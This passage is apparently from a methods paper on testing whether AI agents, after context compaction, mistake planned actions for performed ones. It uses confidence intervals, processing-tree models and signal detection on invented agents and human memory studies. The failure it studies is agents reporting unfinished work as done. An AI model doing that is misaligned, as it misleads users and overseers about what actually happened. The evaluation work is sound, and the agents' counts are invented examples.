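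The mix of events can reverse such a ranking. If we leave out the foils and use the penalties for skipped work, B's average penalty is 0.50 lower than A's on each planned event and 0.10 higher on each performed one. B therefore has the lower total penalty only if more than one event in six is a plan. In the natural log above, with 80 performed and 4 planned events, A would have the lower total, even though mistaking a plan for finished work is penalized five times as heavily as the reverse. This suggests measuring the error rates R_ij on constructed logs, which have enough events of every class, and taking the shares P_i from natural ones.

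There is still little evidence of how much harm these errors do in realistic settings. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) compared failed runs that contained a given compaction error with failed runs that did not. Agents repeated completed work 18.2 percentage points more often when a summary had omitted critical information, and committed to something without verifying it 10.5 points more often when a summary had distorted a constraint or goal. The comparison supports treating the two kinds of error separately, but it covers only failed runs and measures how often each behaviour occurred, not how much damage it did.

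*StateWise* (2026) comes closer to showing cause and effect. It ran 150 cases with a correct memory record, a corrupted version of it, and no record, keeping everything else unchanged. Corrupting that single record could substantially impair the task and lead to unsafe actions. Removing it did less harm but left the agent without information it needed. These results support penalizing a false record more than a missing one, while still penalizing the missing one. The size of each penalty depends on the job, so the tester should set the penalties before seeing any results and report at least one alternative set.

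### Confidence intervals

A score from 100 events is an estimate of how the agent would do on other events. Agent A reported 35 of 100 planned events as performed. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, runs from 26% to 45% for its true rate. Agent B made the same error on 25 of 100, and its interval runs from 18% to 34%.

The more familiar formula, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated evaluations whose true scores they knew. With 100 questions, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. The formula fails when an agent gets everything right or everything wrong, because the interval shrinks to a single point. If an agent misattributes none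 of the four planned events in a natural log, the formula gives an interval of 0% to 0% for the error rate, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 49%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for such cases.

Both kinds of interval assume that the events are independent, and several features of a compaction test break that assumption. The most obvious is repetition. If a tester asks agent A about the 100 planned events 20 times each and treats the 2,000 answers as separate observations, the margin of error appears to shrink from about 9 points to 2, even though the test still covers only 100 events. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore averages the repeated answers to each question before calculating the standard error. Repetition still reduces the variance of the score, up to a limit. In Miller's example, where questions vary evenly from impossible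 to trivial, two answers per question cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds.

Events from the same log are also related. If a summariser drops the heading "still to do", every plan in that summary can turn into a finished action at once. Asking about ten plans then gives little more information than asking about one. Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error:

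SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) )

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of events, s_ic is the score of event i in log c, and s̄ is the average score. The added sum is positive when events in the same log tend to be scored right or wrong together, and near zero when they do not. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one.

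For agent tests, each cluster should be a log with all its summaries, events and repeated answers. Versions of a constructed log that differ only in an event's class also belong in one cluster, since they share most of their text.

Ratios such as ACSIM and the unbiased hit rate do not fit the formula directly. A bootstrap over whole logs, which *evalci* provides for clustered data, is easier. The tester randomly draws as many logs as the test contains, with replacement, and recalculates the score. After repeating the draw and calculation thousands of times, the tester takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. With only a handful of logs, even this interval is likely to be too narrow. Bowyer and colleagues found that ordinary and clustered intervals both failed on small clustered samples, and they favour Bayesian models in which each cluster has its own success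 rate that varies around a common average.

### How many events a test needs

Whether 35% and 25% are really different rates is a question of sample size. The usual approximation for comparing two proportions p₁ and p₂, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, is

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For 0.35 and 0.25, this gives about 330 planned events for each agent, assuming the events are independent and the two agents see different ones. With 100, the invented test is far too small to establish that A and B differ.

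Testing both agents on the same events reduces the number of events needed, because some plans are easy for both and others hard for both. Miller recommends analysing the difference between the two agents' scores on each question. If the scores correlate at 0.5, about 165 events are enough.

Clustering raises the required sample size further, by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of planned events per log and ρ is the correlation between events in the same log. If ρ is 0.2 for the differences between the agents and each log contains ten planned events, the factor is 2.8, and the test needs about 460 planned events in 46 logs. Doubling the planned events per log to 20 only reduces the number of logs to about 40, because the factor rises to 4.8.

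## Separating source memory from guessing with processing-tree models

The counts for agent A cannot show whether it forgets its plans or guesses "performed" too often. Psychologists separate memory from guessing with multinomial processing trees, small probability models of the steps that lead to an answer. Batchelder and Riefer applied them to source memory in *Multinomial Processing Models of Source Monitoring* (1990), and Bayen, Murnane and Erdfelder (1996) introduced the version in wide use today.

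### From branches to answers

A processing tree starts from one kind of test item, such as a performed event, and forks wherever the agent could be in one of two states. Each branch has a probability. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that path, and adding the probabilities of all paths that end in the same answer gives the probability of that answer.

On the old-or-new question alone, the agent detects a real event with probability D, meaning that it knows the event is in its history, and answers yes. Otherwise it guesses yes with probability b. For a foil, the agent knows with probability D that the event is new, and otherwise guesses yes with probability b. An agent that accepts 90% of real events could have D = 0.9 and b = 0, or D = 0 and b = 0.9. Foils distinguish the two agents, because the first accepts none of them and the second accepts 90%.

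This is a two-high-threshold model. It has one threshold for recognising real events and another for recognising foils. Both are "high" because foils never cross the first and real events never cross the second. The 1996 model adds the source question. If the agent detects an event, it also knows the event's class with probability d. If it doesn't know the class, it guesses "performed" with probability g. The table follows a performed event through the tree, using agent A's values (D = 0.8, d = 0.5, b = 0.5, g = 0.7).

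| Path | Answer | Probability | Agent A |
|---|---|---|---|
| detects the event, knows the class | performed | Dd | 0.40 |
| detects the event, guesses "performed" | performed | D(1 − d)g | 0.28 |
| detects the event, guesses "planned" | planned | D(1 − d)(1 − g) | 0.12 |
| misses the event, guesses yes, then "performed" | performed | (1 − D)bg | 0.07 |
| misses the event, guesses yes, then "planned" | planned | (1 − D)b(1 − g) | 0.03 |
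| misses the event, guesses no | no such event | (1 − D)(1 − b) | 0.10 |

The three paths to "performed" add up to 0.75, and agent A did give that answer for 75 of its 100 performed events. The tree for a planned event is the same, except that knowing the class leads to "planned". For the answer "performed", the three trees therefore give

P("performed" | performed) = Dd + D(1 − d)g + (1 − D)bg

P("performed" | planned) = D(1 − d)g + (1 − D)bg

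P("performed" | foil) = (1 − D)bg

### Fitting the three agents by hand

The equations also work backwards, from answers to parameters. Denied real events have probability (1 − D)(1 − b) and accepted foils (1 − D)b, which together make 1 − D. So

D = 1 − (share of real events denied) − (share of foils accepted)

The parameter b is the accepted foils divided by that sum, and g is the fraction of accepted foils that the agent labels "performed". Subtracting the second of the three equations above from the first gives Dd, and dividing by D gives d. For agent A, D = 1 − 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.80, and d = (0.75 − 0.35) / 0.80 = 0.50.

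| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, event detected | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| d, class known | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| b, guesses that an event is old | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| g, guesses "performed" | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Agents A and B remember equally well and differ only in how they guess. Both have to guess the class of about half of the real events, and g determines how often they guess each class. An instruction to treat every entry as unfinished unless the summary states otherwise would lower A's g. A would then skip less work and repeat more, but it would still make 50 misattributions. To reduce the total without making the agent deny more events, the summary has to preserve the class of more events.

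Agent C was less accurate on recognised events than the others (0.64 against 0.72), but its d is the same. C accepts 70 of 100 real events, and 30 of those are lucky guesses about events it has lost, so it can only guess their class. A and B each accept 90, of which only 10 are lucky guesses. C's summariser therefore drops too many events, but the events it keeps come with their class as often as A's do.

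That last conclusion needs more data than this test provides. With 100 events of each kind, a rough 95% interval for d runs from 0.35 to 0.65 for agent A and from 0.2 to 0.8 for agent C. The test provides stronger evidence about g. If d is the same for both classes, every misattribution and every accepted foil shows which way the agent guessed. Agent A guessed "performed" in 42 of 60 such cases (35 plans and 7 foils) and agent B in 30 of 60. That difference is significant at the 5% level (p ≈ 0.03), while the 35 and 25 misattributed plans alone were not enough to distinguish the two agents.

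With real data, no set of parameters reproduces the counts exactly, and software searches for the set that comes closest. The usual distance is

G² = 2 Σ O ln(O / E)

where O is an observed count, E the count the model predicts, and the sum runs over all cells of the table. To test whether two agents have the same g, the tester fits the model once with separate values and once with a shared one. If sharing raises G² by more than 3.84, the difference is significant at the 5% level.

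### More unknowns than data

The hand calculation worked because it used only four parameters. A full model of the same test has eight. D can differ between performed events, planned events and foils, d can differ between the two classes of event, and b is the sixth. Source guessing adds two more, because an agent may guess the source differently for an event it recognises than for one it only supposes is old. The test has three rows of three answers each, and the proportions in each row add up to 1, so the table has only six free proportions. Infinitely many sets of the eight parameters fit it perfectly, which means the model is not identifiable. Researchers make it identifiable by setting some parameters equal.

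Studies set D differently, especially for foils. Schaper and Bayen (2025), in *Manipulating belief partially remedies the metamemory expectancy illusion in schema-based source monitoring*, follow custom and use a single D for the two sources and for foils. Bell, Mieth and Kroneisen (2025), in *Adaptive memory*, set D for foils to the average of the D values for the two sources. In one experiment, Cooper and colleagues could not estimate D for foils from the data, so they removed it, which amounts to setting it to zero.

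The choice changes the three agents' estimates, even though the counts are the same. If an agent can never know that a foil is new, every rejected foil is a guess. Agent A then has D = 0.89, b = 0.1 and d = 0.45, and agent C has D = 0.57, b = 0.3 and d = 0.35. The model still fits perfectly, but the estimates of source memory, d, are no longer equal.

A second test can show whether the agent detects foils if it changes how the agent guesses but not what it remembers. The tester could ask the questions again in fresh copies of the agent, this time telling it to answer yes when in doubt. Suppose agent A then accepts 16% of the foils instead of 10%. The share of real events it denies should fall from 10% to 4% if it detects foils as well as it detects real events, but only to about 9% if it never detects foils.

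Bell and colleagues made their model testable in a related way. With six parameters in each of two conditions, the model matched the twelve free proportions whatever the data were. They then assumed the same b in both conditions, which made it possible for the model to fail, and the test did not reject it (G² = 0.92 with one degree of freedom, p = 0.34).

Question design also limits what a tester can estimate. Earlier in the same experiment, Bell and colleagues asked participants a single yes-or-no question about each word: whether they had judged it for one particular purpose. They did not analyse those answers further, because two response categories cannot separate recognition, source memory and guessing. "Did you back up `orders`?" has the same problem, in addition to being a leading question.

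### Four classes

With performed, reported, inferred and planned events plus foils, the table has five rows of five answers, which gives 20 free proportions. The model has a D for each row, a d for each class, one b, and a set of source-guessing probabilities. The four guessing probabilities add up to 1, so three are free. The model therefore has 13 free parameters if the agent guesses the same way about recognised and unrecognised events, and 16 if it doesn't.

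The twenty proportions are not enough to determine the 13 parameters. If the agent guesses the same way throughout, its wrong answers fall into the same proportions in every row, so most of the additional cells are redundant. D for foils can still take a range of values, with b and the other parameters shifting to compensate. A model with four classes therefore needs the same restriction on D as a model with two, or the second test with a more lenient instruction.

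Processing-tree models also need more data, specifically more misattributions and accepted foils, because the guessing probabilities are estimated from these errors. If an agent accepts 5 of 100 foils, those foils provide only five answers across four classes. The no-history condition from the control experiments helps because every answer in it is a guess. Constructed logs with equal numbers of each class supply the remaining data.

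### Scoring channel and status together

A misattribution can get an event's channel, status, or both wrong. Meiser's multidimensional model extends the 1996 tree to sources with two features. *The importance of truth* (Ford and Nieznański, 2025) applied it to data from 82 students who read 36 trivia statements, each labelled true or false and important or unimportant. At test, the students first decided whether a statement was old and then chose one of the four label combinations.

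For a recognised item, the model allows three states. The person retrieves both features together with probability d. Failing that, they may retrieve each feature separately, with its own probability e, and they guess whatever is still missing. The probability of getting both features right is then

P = d + (1 − d) × [e₁ + (1 − e₁)a₁] × [e₂ + (1 − e₂)a₂]

where a₁ and a₂ are the probabilities of guessing each feature correctly. Ford and Nieznański found joint retrieval almost only for statements that were both true and important (0.42, against 0.04 to 0.06 for the other combinations). They analysed only the statements that students said they consciously recollected.

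A test for agents can cross two channels with two statuses using events from the migration log:

| | Happened | Intended |
|---|---|---|
| From the agent itself | backup of `orders` | test run |
| From the user | staging runs the new version | Priya will switch off the old server |

Suppose two agents each get the channel right for 75% of recognised events and the status right for 75%. The first retrieves both features half of the time and neither otherwise (d = 0.5, e = 0), while the second retrieves each feature independently half of the time (d = 0, e = 0.5). If both guess at even odds, the first gets both features right for 62.5% of events and the second for 56%. The first agent's summariser is probably dropping whole phrases such as "Priya said she will", while the second's is probably losing the speaker in some entries and the tense in others. Detecting this six-point difference takes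 several hundred events per agent.

The full version of this model has 24 parameters for 20 free proportions. Ford and Nieznański reduced it to 14 by using the same guessing probabilities for recognised and unrecognised items, one value of e per feature, and a single D for both foils and true, important statements. They also estimated separate parameters for each student, because pooled answers can make two features look linked when they are not. Pooling would cause the same problem for agents if some logs produce clear summaries and others poor ones.

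### Does the event come before its source?

In all these trees, the agent first detects the event and then may know its source. Cooper and colleagues questioned that order in 2017. In the usual tree, which they call Item-Source, source memory is a part of event memory. In their alternative, Source-Item, a person first tries to retrieve the event together with its source. If that fails, they may still recognise the event alone from a feeling of familiarity.

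Cooper and colleagues compared the two trees with conventional accuracy scores in two experiments. In the first, participants saw objects on background scenes, then saw them again and judged whether each object had moved. In the second, participants recalled whether drawings had appeared at the top or bottom of a screen and gave their confidence. The table shows which abilities were significantly worse in the older or impaired group.

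| Comparison | Conventional scores | Item-Source tree | Source-Item tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 younger and 18 older adults, scenes | event and source memory | source memory | source memory |
| 18 older adults and 3 patients with hippocampal damage, scenes | neither | event and source memory | event and source memory |
| 12 younger and 12 older adults, screen positions | neither | event memory | neither |
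| 12 older adults and 105 with mild memory problems, screen positions | event and source memory | source memory | source memory |

The Source-Item tree also fitted the data from the second experiment much better (G² = 42.5 against 126.9 for the younger and older adults), which Cooper and colleagues counted in its favour.

Kellen and Singmann (2017) disputed this in a comment, arguing that the order of a tree does not commit anyone to a theory of memory as long as each parameter has the same meaning wherever it occurs. The trees for the second experiment broke this rule by using the same letter for different probabilities in different branches, which explained the difference in fit. Cooper, Greve and Henson (2017) accepted the criticism in their reply, *Assumptions behind scoring source and item memory impact on conclusions about memory*, and withdrew their argument based on fit. They maintained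 that conclusions depend on the tree even when both trees are well formed and fit equally well.

Their example uses invented values and two equations that turn the parameters of one tree into those of the other:

D = 1 − (1 − S)(1 − F)

d = S / D

Here S is the probability of retrieving event and source together, F is the probability of recognising the event when that fails, and D and d are the parameters of the usual tree. Suppose S is 0.6 for healthy people and 0.4 for patients, and F is 0.8 for both. In the Source-Item tree, the patients have a deficit only in S. In the usual tree, D is 0.92 for healthy people and 0.88 for patients, so the patients also seem to have worse event memory. Neither result is wrong, because D includes events retrieved together with their source and F does not.

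The reply's algebra is convincing, but the experiments add little to it. The third row of the table is the only group comparison in which the trees led to different conclusions, and it comes from the experiment with the faulty trees. In the first experiment, the trees led to the same conclusions in both group comparisons and differed only on the event memory of one of the three patients. The choice between conventional scores and a tree changed the conclusions far more often than the choice between trees.

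Whether agents A and C have equal source memory depends on the order of the tree. In the Source-Item tree, A has S = 0.40 and C has S = 0.20, so C retains the class of half as many events as A, although both retain the class of the same share (d) of the events they detect. S is useful for deciding whether to rely on the agent, and d for repairing the summariser. Since S = D × d, a report can give both without choosing between the trees.

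### Guessing from what is typical

People who have forgotten a source rarely guess at random. In *The Nature of Knowledge Reliance in Source Guessing*, Wulff (2020) describes source guesses as educated guesses. They draw on general knowledge, such as stereotypes about what young and old people say, and on what participants learn during the experiment, such as that three quarters of the items of one kind came from the same source. According to the probability-matching account, which several studies support, people match their guesses to the proportions they noticed and use general knowledge when they noticed none.

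Schaper and Bayen's data show how much this can distort a simple score. They used the kitchen and bathroom items described earlier. The 60 participants in the control group of their first experiment gave these answers:

| Item | "Expected room" | "Unexpected room" | "New" |
|---|---|---|---|
| from the expected room | 1,138 | 323 | 459 |
| from the unexpected room | 405 | 987 | 528 |
| not studied | 137 | 70 | 1,713 |

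Among recognised items, participants named the right room for 78% of those from the expected room and 71% of those from the unexpected one. This conditional accuracy suggests better source memory for expected pairings, such as a toothbrush in the bathroom, than for unexpected ones, such as shampoo in the kitchen. But participants also placed two thirds of the new items they accepted in the expected room, which must have been guessing because those items had never been shown in any room. After correcting for guessing, with g at 0.65, Schaper and Bayen estimated source memory at 0.27 for expected rooms and 0.63 for unexpected ones, the reverse of what conditional accuracy suggests. The result held up in their second experiment.

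The hand calculation on the pooled counts gives D = 0.64, g = 0.66, and source memory of 0.39 for expected rooms and 0.67 for unexpected rooms. D and g agree with the published values. The published source memory values are lower because Schaper and Bayen estimated parameters for each person, but the hand-calculated values lie within their uncertainty intervals. The interval for expected rooms is wide, from 0.05 to 0.51, because answers for those rooms provide little information about memory. A participant who usually guesses "bathroom" for a toothbrush will usually be right even without remembering.

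For commands such as backups and test runs, the typical class is "performed", since one expects an agent to have run them. An agent that scores 95% on performed backups and 60% on planned ones may retain the class of both equally often and guess "performed" when it has lost the class. To adapt the human design, a tester can define g as the probability of guessing the typical class and construct logs in which half of the events have an atypical class.

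Guessing also shifts with circumstances. In a study by Bell and colleagues, participants judged how useful words were for either surviving in a wilderness or moving house abroad. In the final test, the guessing parameter g for "survival" was 0.45 for words that an earlier test had asked about in connection with survival, and 0.35 for words it had asked about in connection with moving. Likewise, a value of g for an agent applies only to the model, prompt and kind of summary used to estimate it.

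### What counts as a guess for a language model

When these participants forget a source, they have no text to consult, but an agent after compaction still has the summary. If the summariser drops the source of a sentence such as "The test run is complete", the agent may take the sentence to describe something it did itself. That answer counts as a guess in the tree, although it comes from a reasonable reading of the text.

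Two studies of factual questions support distinguishing kinds of unfounded answer. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) sorts language model completions into exact recall, guesswork and heuristics, which include answers suggested by the prompt's wording or by a person's name. When the researchers blocked the model's access to the subject of the question, answers driven by the wording became more probable, so they evidently did not depend on the subject. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) examines cases in which the capital a model has memorised competes with a different city in its context. The researchers read the model's reply and also compared the probabilities it assigned to the two cities, and the two methods largely agreed. A tester with access to probabilities could compare those of the four class names in the same way.

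For an agent reading a summary, at least three habits could produce the answer "performed":

| Habit | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| reading flat statements in the past tense as the agent's own acts | give the agent a hand-written summary with all events but no classes |
| expecting the class that is typical of such events | ask for the likeliest class without any history |
| preferring an answer because of its position or letter | rotate the options |

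The first habit concerns only events the agent finds in its summary, so the tester cannot assume that the agent guesses the same way about events it has lost. An invented agent D shows the danger of assuming this. It answers performed / planned / no such event 83 / 7 / 10 percent of the time for performed events, 43 / 47 / 10 percent for planned events and 5 / 5 / 90 percent for foils. Two accounts fit these figures exactly, both with event detection at 0.8 and b at 0.5.

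In one account, the agent knows the class of half of the detected events in each class. For the other half it answers "performed" 95% of the time, because it reads flat sentences as finished work, and for events it has lost it guesses at even odds. In the other account, it knows the class of 95% of detected performed events but only 5% of detected plans, and all its guesses are at even odds. If the first account is right, the remedy is clearer wording in all entries, whereas the second would require a summariser that stops neglecting plans. Analyses usually assume that the agent guesses the same way for detected and lost events, which rules out the first account before the analysis begins.

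The tester can decide between them by giving the agent a summary that lists every event without its class, which guarantees that source memory is zero. This experiment is impossible with people. An agent that reads flat sentences as finished work will answer "performed" for about 95% of the entries, and an agent that guesses evenly will do so for about half.

### Assumptions that compaction may break

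The trees have no branch for remembering the wrong source, so they count every misattribution as a guess. But a summariser can write "I ran the tests" about tests that never ran, and an agent that reads the summary correctly then reports a false source. In their second experiment, Cooper and colleagues added a parameter for confident retrieval of the wrong source. They could estimate it only because participants rated their confidence. For agents, the blind reader can count the false sources in the summary, and the tester can fit the tree to the remaining events.

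G² also assumes that answers are independent, but answers about events from the same log are not. Recent human studies fit a hierarchical version of the tree, with separate parameters for each participant, and a tester can do the same for each log. Schaper and Bayen had 60 people per group with 96 answers each, which suggests how large a test such a fit needs.

If a model always picks its most probable answer, it will call the same unlabelled entry "performed" twenty times out of twenty, even if that answer is only a default. Repeating the question therefore does not help distinguish remembered answers from defaults. A g of 0.7 then describes how the model's answers divide across events.

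Finally, processing-tree models treat memory as all or nothing, while other models treat it as evidence of varying strength. *Signal Detection and Threshold Models of Source Memory* compared a model of each type in five experiments and judged them equally valid as measurement tools.

No published study seems to have fitted a processing tree to an agent's answers after compaction, so it is unclear how well these assumptions hold there. Researchers validated the 1996 model on people by checking that its parameters measure the processes they stand for, and the same check is easy with agents. The tester takes a hand-written summary that states every class, deletes the classes from a random half of the entries, and fits the model to the agent's answers before and after the deletion. The estimate of d should fall by about half, while D and b should not change. If they also change, the tree is not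 separating source memory from the rest of the agent's behaviour.

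## Signal detection measures and confidence

Processing trees assume that an agent either knows an event's class or guesses. Signal detection theory assumes that every event gives the agent some evidence about its class, strong for some events and weak for others. The two approaches can give different estimates of source memory from the same answers.

### Evidence on a scale

Suppose each event the agent recognises has a position on a scale from "clearly planned" to "clearly performed". A backup with a file name and a success code is near the performed end, and a test run under the heading "still to do" is near the planned end. The performed events form a bell curve around one average, the planned events form another around a different average, and the two curves overlap. The agent answers "performed" whenever an event lies above a threshold. *Visual memory*, a review article, similarly describes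 recognition as a process in which the memory system returns a strength signal for each item tested.

Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a paper on when language models should act, gives the standard formulas:

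d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

For source memory, the hit rate H is the share of performed events that the agent calls performed, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of planned events that it calls performed. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the agent cannot tell performed events from planned ones, and a negative c means it tends to answer "performed". The table applies the formulas to the events that agents A, B and C recognised.

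| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 75/90 = 0.83 | 65/90 = 0.72 | 45/70 = 0.64 |
| False-alarm rate | 35/90 = 0.39 | 25/90 = 0.28 | 25/70 = 0.36 |
| d′ | 1.25 | 1.18 | 0.73 |
| c | −0.34 | 0 | 0 |

A and B have nearly the same sensitivity, but A's threshold is lower. That difference in c is significant at the 5% level (p ≈ 0.02) if the events are independent. The d′ values are less certain, with 95% intervals of about ±0.4, so we cannot conclude from this test that C's sensitivity is lower than A's.

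The formulas fail when a rate is 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. The usual remedy, the log-linear correction, adds 0.5 to the number of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of events:

corrected rate = (count + 0.5) / (N + 1)

An agent that misattributes none of four planned events then has a false-alarm rate of 0.5/5 = 0.10. The tester should correct every rate, not only the extreme ones, so that all agents are treated alike. The correction also caps d′ at 2.77 with five events per class, 3.38 with ten and 5.16 with a hundred, so high values from tests of different lengths are not comparable.

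### Why the tree and d′ disagree

The processing tree gave all three agents the same source memory (0.5), but agent C's d′ is well below the others'. The gap comes from C's 30 lucky guesses about events it has lost, which the d′ calculation includes. If the tree is right, leaving them out gives C a hit rate of 0.75, a false-alarm rate of 0.25 and a d′ of 1.35, the same as B's under the same rule. With agents, the tester can make this correction directly by calculating d′ only from events in the summary.

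Scoring only recognised events can also miss source memory. In *Source memory for unrecognized items*, Starns, Hicks and colleagues found that people could name the source of words they had just failed to recognise. This happened when people believed that only 25% of the test words were old, which made them cautious about answering "old", but not when they believed that 75% were. A cautious agent may likewise deny an event whose class it could still name, so the tester should also ask the source question about denied events, in a fresh copy of the agent.

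The small difference in d′ between A and B comes from guessing. In the tree, a stronger tendency to guess "performed" raises the hit and false-alarm rates by the same amount, so H − FA stays at 0.44 for both agents, but d′ changes. An agent with the same memory that guesses "performed" 90% of the time would have a hit rate of 0.94, a false-alarm rate of 0.50 and a d′ of 1.59, which looks like better memory.

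The reverse error occurs if evidence is graded and the tree model is used. Lowering B's threshold until its hit rate reaches 0.94 would raise its false-alarm rate to 0.66, and the tree's estimate of B's source memory would be 0.32 instead of 0.50. In either case, using the wrong model makes a change in bias look like a change in memory.

The tester can decide between the two models by changing the agent's bias while keeping the summary fixed. Suppose agent A is told to answer "performed" only when certain, and its false-alarm rate falls to 5%. The tree model predicts that A still identifies 49% of the recognised performed events, while signal detection theory predicts 35%. Distinguishing these predictions requires roughly 200 recognised performed events.

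Instructions of this kind move the threshold in current models. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium tasks with two possible answers, such as judging whether a sentence came from speech or writing. When the prompt stated that one answer carried a high risk, all three models shifted c in the expected direction.

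### Curves from confidence ratings

Confidence ratings provide several thresholds from a single test. In this invented example, agent A also says whether it is sure of each answer.

| Recognised events | Performed, sure | Performed, unsure | Planned, unsure | Planned, sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 performed | 50 | 25 | 11 | 4 |
| 90 planned | 12 | 23 | 26 | 29 |

Counting only the first column as "performed" applies a strict threshold. Counting the first two columns gives A's ordinary answers, and counting the first three applies a lenient threshold.

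| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | H − FA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.56 | 0.13 | 1.25 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary | 0.83 | 0.39 | 1.25 | 0.44 |
| Lenient | 0.96 | 0.68 | 1.24 | 0.28 |

Plotting hits against false alarms produces a receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. With graded evidence, the curve bows outwards and d′ is constant along it, as here. Under a simple threshold model, the curve is a straight line and H − FA is constant. The area under the curve (AUC), which Advani used to test judges, is here the probability that a random performed event receives a more "performed" rating than a random planned one, with ties counting as half.

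The formula for d′ assumes that both bell curves are equally wide. Plotting z(H) against z(FA) tests this, because the points then fall on a line whose slope s is the width of the planned curve divided by that of the performed curve. If s differs from 1, the measure to use is

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(FA)]

which equals d′ when s = 1. Unequal widths seem to be common in language models. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested whether the probability that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters gave to their answers separated right answers to factual questions from wrong ones. The slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions, and lower for the two models with instruction training (0.52 to 0.63) than is typical of human recognition memory (about 0.8).

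Cacioli's comparison of two models shows why a report should include the ROC curve as well as the summary numbers. He concludes that Mistral separates right from wrong answers better than Llama 3, because its d_a is 1.97 against 1.39. But Mistral's AUC is lower, at 0.713 against 0.773. Under the bell-curve model, these AUCs correspond to d_a values of about 0.8 for Mistral and 1.06 for Llama 3. The cause may be his formula, which applies the factor s to z(H) instead of to z(FA). This inflates d_a when the threshold is extreme, as it was here. He also warns that Mistral's d_a depends heavily on how he grouped the probabilities, while the AUC does not.

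### Threshold or continuous memory in people

Psychologists have argued since the late 1990s about whether human source memory is graded. In *The Contribution of Recollection and Familiarity to Recognition and Source-Memory Judgments* (1999), Yonelinas separated recollection, which succeeds or fails, from familiarity, which varies in strength. If two sources are equally familiar, only recollection can tell them apart, and the source ROC curve should be a straight line. His curves were inconsistent with several alternative models, including signal detection with unequal variances.

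Slotnick, Klein and colleagues (2000), in *An Analysis of Signal Detection and Threshold Models of Source Memory*, reached the opposite conclusion. The source curves bent in all three of their experiments, which they took as evidence for graded memory. In the first experiment, 24 students studied 80 nouns, half in a man's voice and half in a woman's. The students then rated 120 words on 7-point scales for how confident they were that each word was new, that a man had spoken it and that a woman had. The researchers combined the two voice ratings into one 13-point scale running from one voice to the other.

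The two accounts also differ on confident mistakes. Under the threshold account, a person whose memory exceeds the threshold knows the source, so the surest answers should always be right. Jeye, Karanian and Slotnick (2016), in *Spatial Memory Activity Distributions Indicate the Hippocampus Operates in a Continuous Manner*, asked 16 people whether shapes had appeared on the left or the right. On average, participants were "very sure" and wrong about roughly 3 of 126 left shapes and 2 of 126 right ones. Jeye and colleagues count these error rates, which were reliably above zero, as evidence against the threshold model. A few accidental responses or high-confidence guesses could also produce them.

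Neither model fit the participants' curve in that study, but the threshold model fit much worse (χ² of 525, against 30 for the graded model). Jeye and colleagues note that forgotten items can flatten a curve, which would explain why the graded model also failed.

*Signal Detection and Threshold Models of Source Memory* makes the more basic objection that curves built from ratings cannot refute a threshold model. For example, a tree reproduces all eight counts in Agent A's invented ratings exactly if A says "sure" 95% of the time when it knows that an event was performed, but 62.5% when it knows that one was planned. The bend in the curve then comes from how A uses the rating scale. For this reason, the paper's experiments manipulated response bias directly. They found neither model superior.

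Later models treat memory for an event and memory for its source as separate dimensions. Some also assume that a person who paid little attention to an item may have no evidence of its source. Mixing such items with well-remembered ones flattens the curve.

Summaries probably create a similar mixture, because some entries state their source and others do not. An agent that reads both kinds may produce a curve that fits neither a pure threshold model nor a single pair of bell curves. The tester can check this by plotting a separate curve for each kind of entry.

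### Four classes

A single d′ measures how well the agent separates two classes, and the four classes form six pairs. The simplest method is to calculate d′ for each pair from a question with only two answers, such as "Had you already run the tests, or did you intend to run them?" Pairs can also come from the full four-class table, but some answers will then fall outside the pair. For example, if the agent calls a planned event "inferred", its answer is neither a correct "planned" nor a false "performed".

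Six separate values ignore what the pairs have in common, so a multidimensional model puts the classes at different points in one space. The channel and status fields of the answer key suggest two axes. Performed and planned events share a channel and differ in status, while the backup and the user's claim about staging share a status and differ in channel. Suppose that d′ is 1.2 for the first difference and 0.9 for the second. If the two kinds of evidence are independent, the distance between a planned event and the user's claim, which differ in both, is

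√(1.2² + 0.9²) = 1.5

A clearly different result would mean that the evidence for channel and the evidence for status are linked. Inferred events need another position on the status axis because their status is "believed".

### Does confidence separate right answers from wrong ones?

Psychologists distinguish the first-order question, whether an agent's answers separate the classes, from the second-order question, whether its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. An agent with informative confidence can recheck only the events it doubts. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) reports that models with more informative confidence gained more accuracy when they answered only the half of the questions they were most confident about (rank correlation 0.80).

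The second-order AUC is the probability that a random right answer carries more confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. In the table of ratings above, agent A was sure of 79 of its 130 right answers and 16 of its 50 wrong ones. With only two confidence levels, the area is

½ × (1 + 79/130 − 16/50) = 0.64

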